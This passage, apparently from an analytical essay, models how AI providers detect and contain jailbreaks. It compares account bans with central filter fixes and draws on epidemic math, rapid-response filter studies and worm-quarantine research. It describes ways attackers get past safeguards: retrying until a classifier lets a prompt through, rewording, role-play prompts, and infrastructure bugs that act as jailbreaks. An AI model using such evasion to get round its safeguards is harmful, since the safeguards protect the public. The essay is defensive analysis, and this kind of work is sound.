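Nobody appears to have published how often such tips lead to bans, or how long they take. Speed matters because a returning operator may have changed payment details and network addresses by the time another company receives them. Sharing personal details also makes mistakes more harmful, since one wrongful ban could lead to several. The text of a jailbreak is safer to share because it usually identifies nobody, and it remains useful after its writer opens a new account.

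## When one detection can protect every account

A provider that has the text of a jailbreak can block it for every account at once by changing its filters or the model itself. Health officials can't protect everyone at once, even with a perfect vaccine. The provider's fix also covers accounts under zero data retention (ZDR) if the provider runs real-time classifiers on them, as Anthropic does.

In 2026, one jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. When Claude Fable 5 returned around the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

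Suppose a fix stops a share b of the people who would otherwise have used a jailbreak. Each case then leads to R0(1 − b) new cases, so R falls below 1 if b is greater than 1 − 1/R0. Tracing success must exceed the same threshold when every account is covered. By this reckoning, a fix that stopped 99% of would-be users would contain any jailbreak with an R0 below 100.

But stopping 99% of attempts can stop fewer than 99% of users, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who made 69 attempts would have even odds of succeeding at least once. A provider would also have to watch for repeated attempts.

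### How soon the provider notices

The provider can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, so coverage still matters, but mainly for how early the first detection comes. Suppose m accounts have used a jailbreak. The provider covers each of them with probability c, and has a chance d of noticing the jailbreak in an account that it covers. The chance that it misses the jailbreak in any one account is 1 − cd. If the accounts are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − cd)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one detection is

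1 − (1 − cd)ᵐ

The table uses a d of 10%, which is only an illustration.

| Coverage | Chance of a detection among 100 accounts | Accounts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 5% | 39% | 598 |
| 20% | 87% | 149 |
| 50% | 99% | 59 |
| 80% | More than 99.9% | 36 |

This curve has no threshold, because at any coverage above zero the provider will almost certainly notice the jailbreak if enough accounts use it. The number of accounts needed for a 95% chance of noticing is roughly 3/(cd), so doubling the coverage halves that number. The early gains in coverage are therefore the largest, whereas with tracing the last few uncovered accounts mattered most. Going from 1% to 5% coverage lowers the number needed by about 2,400, and going from 80% to 100% lowers it by seven.

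If the provider detects nothing in uncovered accounts, the product cd is also the detection share q, which is 2% at 20% coverage. In de Meijere and colleagues' model, with an R0 of 2 and five contacts per case, tracing cannot contain the spread, however fast it is, if q is below 11%. A provider may therefore detect far too few cases to contain a jailbreak by tracing but still notice it early enough to fix it.

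Low coverage mostly delays detection. If the number of accounts that have used the jailbreak doubles every four days, it takes about eight days to grow from 36 to 149, so detection comes about eight days later with 20% coverage than with 80%.

If people who use the jailbreak avoid covered accounts, the formula fails unless c is the coverage of those people rather than of all accounts. A provider could cover 80% of its accounts but only 1% of the jailbreak's users. Then 2,995 accounts, instead of 36, would have to use the jailbreak before the provider was likely to notice, and it would never notice if it covered none of them.

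Real-time classifiers help because they can raise an alert in an account whose history the provider doesn't keep. If they had a 2% chance of raising one in each uncovered account, a provider with 20% coverage would need 82 accounts instead of 149 for a 95% chance of at least one detection. The provider can also learn of a jailbreak without observing any account, from a public forum or from a researcher who reports it for a reward.

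The assumption of independence is less plausible. Accounts that use the same jailbreak send much the same text, so a classifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the classifier catches a new jailbreak 20% of the time and a 50% chance that it never does. The average d is still 10%, but the chance of a detection can't exceed 50%, even with full coverage and a million users.

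### From a few examples to a new filter

A provider that notices a jailbreak has to block more than that exact text. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can do with very few examples. The study used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, including GPT-4o, each behind a filter that checked prompts before they reached the model, and compared five ways of updating the defences.

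In the most successful method, a language model used one example of each strategy to write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the filter on these imitations together with harmless prompts. This reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of modified versions absent from the filter's training data by 93.6%.

When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the imitations as well. Another method, in which a language model wrote rules for matching text, was nearly as quick to stop further attacks of the same kind but did noticeably worse against the modified versions.

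These results are encouraging, but they are from 2024, and the researchers chose the modified versions in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can test a new filter and look for its gaps. They also assumed that somebody could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so they did not address how to notice one.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate that step too. Their filter flags prompts that differ from its training data, then updates itself on them. In their tests, it flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. This approach can miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

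Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* when they ran AdaptiveGuard on six new threats. Two of the threats were kinds of misinformation written in plain language. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing odd about them, so it never updated itself.

Ming and colleagues' system has been updating a commercial filter at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, since April 2026. After Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the filter, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system then checks the examples, retrains the filter and tests it before release. Handling each threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process.

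In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples, and staff had to take over. It also can't yet handle attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Sangfor has kept the human confirmation because without it somebody could corrupt the filter by feeding the system misleading prompts.

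One detection would not be enough for this system, which needs at least 30 examples of each threat. Stored prompts could supply them. With a d of 10%, by the time the provider has a 95% chance of having noticed a jailbreak, about 30 covered accounts will have used it, whether coverage is 20% (of 149) or 80% (of 36). A search for the jailbreak's text could find most of them. If the provider stored nothing and had to notice 30 uses separately, it would need 1,500 accounts on average at 20% coverage. (Thirty copies of one text would be less useful than thirty different versions, of course.)

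Filters also need regular retraining, because jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of their 2023 data and didn't update it. Its share of missed jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, compared with 4% for the fixed detector. Both versions wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on human labels worked no better.

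Self-training worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, and because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. It also needed enough human labels at the start, since detectors that began with one week of labels instead of a month did clearly worse. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were missing from its training data.

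### Filters and blacklists against computer worms

More than twenty years ago, computer security researchers faced a similar choice between blocking the carrier and blocking the content. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. Two years later, in *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways of containing it.

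One was a blacklist of infected computers, whose messages every other computer would ignore. This resembles banning accounts, since defenders have to identify each new infection. The other was a content filter that blocked messages containing the worm, so defenders had to identify the worm only once to block it everywhere. To limit infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after a day, defenders had to blacklist each computer within 20 minutes of its infection, but they could take two hours from the start of the outbreak to put the filter in place. If the worm spread ten times as fast, even limiting infections to 10% required them to react within 3 minutes with the blacklist or 18 minutes with the filter.

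These figures are for the case where every computer takes part. When Moore and colleagues put filters on three-quarters of customer networks, with the same two-hour reaction time, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 largest internet service providers kept infections below 5%, because nearly all traffic passes through those companies. But even filters at the 100 largest couldn't keep infections by the faster worm below 18%, because it spread along the few routes they didn't cover.

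An AI provider is in a better position, because it can put a filter in front of its model everywhere it offers the model. It still has to make sure the filter works in all those places. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a set of filters against jailbreaks, reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could themselves act as jailbreaks. It recommends testing the complete system in every environment where it runs, and having people attack it regularly in addition to running automated tests.

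*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) showed that only a small number of computers need to run modified software that detects attacks. When one of them detects an attack, it sends the other computers an alert containing the attack. Each recipient replays the attack in an isolated copy of its own software to check that the danger is real, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. It then builds a filter against the attack.

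Costa and colleagues simulated this with three real worms. Detectors on 0.1% of the vulnerable computers kept infections below 5%, even for Slammer, which at its peak doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. An alert reached almost every computer in about 2.5 seconds. The first-detection formula gives a similar result. If c is 0.1% and d is 100%, the chance of a detection reaches 95% after attacks on 2,995 computers, or 4% of the 75,000 that Slammer could infect.

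Jailbreaks are harder to contain in this way for two reasons. People who use them may know which accounts a provider monitors, whereas Costa and colleagues placed their detectors at random, on computers the worms couldn't identify. People can also word a jailbreak in endless ways, while worms exploited precise software flaws, which let the filter for Slammer block every variation of the attack without blocking anything else.

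### The cost to honest users

A filter that blocks jailbreaks will also block some legitimate requests. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, like that of Piet and colleagues' detector, a filter that checks ten million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Each of these errors is usually much less serious than a wrongful ban, because the customer keeps the account and can rephrase the request. But a central fix exposes every customer to them, including those who have nothing to do with the jailbreak.

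People use role-play in jailbreaks, but also for fiction, games and training exercises, so a filter that targets it can block many legitimate requests. In Ming and colleagues' test, Sangfor's filter initially caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After Sangfor retrained it, the filter caught slightly more of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

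The improvement depended on harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. A provider in a hurry may not have many of these, so its first fix could be much too broad. It may be sensible to release the fix anyway and narrow it later if the jailbreak helps people make weapons. For a jailbreak that mostly produces swearing, waiting a day for a better filter would be less disruptive.

Whoever controls the filter decides what counts as harmful for all its users, so the same system that blocks a dangerous jailbreak within a day could block a political opinion just as quickly. One of the new threats Sangfor added, for example, was misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

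### Where tracing is still needed

Fixing a jailbreak can't take back what people have already obtained with it. Suppose 149 accounts have used a jailbreak when the provider notices it, and the number doubles every four days. About 28 more accounts will use it before the fix if the fix takes 24 hours, and about 136 more if it takes 90 hours. If a popular post brings in 1,000 users on the first evening, even a 16-hour fix will come too late to stop most of them.

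For minor misuse, the provider may not need to find these earlier users, since the jailbreak has stopped working. Finding them matters much more when one answer could help someone cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues caution against relying on rapid response alone in such cases. The provider would then want to search its stored prompts for everyone who had used the jailbreak. It could find about 30 of the 149 accounts at 20% coverage and about 119 at 80%, and a central fix would not help it identify the rest.

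Tracing also remains useful when people reword a jailbreak faster than the provider can fix it. Moore and colleagues describe the extreme case for worms, in which every infected computer sends out a different version. Defenders would then need a separate signature for each version, and content filtering would work no better than a blacklist. A fix that catches only some versions still makes tracing easier. If R0 is 3 and the fix stops half of would-be users, each case leads to 1.5 new ones. With random mixing and perfect tracing, containment then requires 67% coverage instead of 91%.

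Users of a blocked jailbreak can also switch to another provider, where the first provider's fix and tracing don't apply. If the second provider receives the jailbreak's text, it can make its own fix.

Stolen access and many kinds of fraud involve no jailbreak. A thief with a company's key may ask for the same programming help as its employees, and the studio with the fake dating profiles needed only conversation and edited portraits. A filter that blocked such requests would also block them from honest customers. So the provider has to link the operation's accounts and ban them faster than the operator can replace them.
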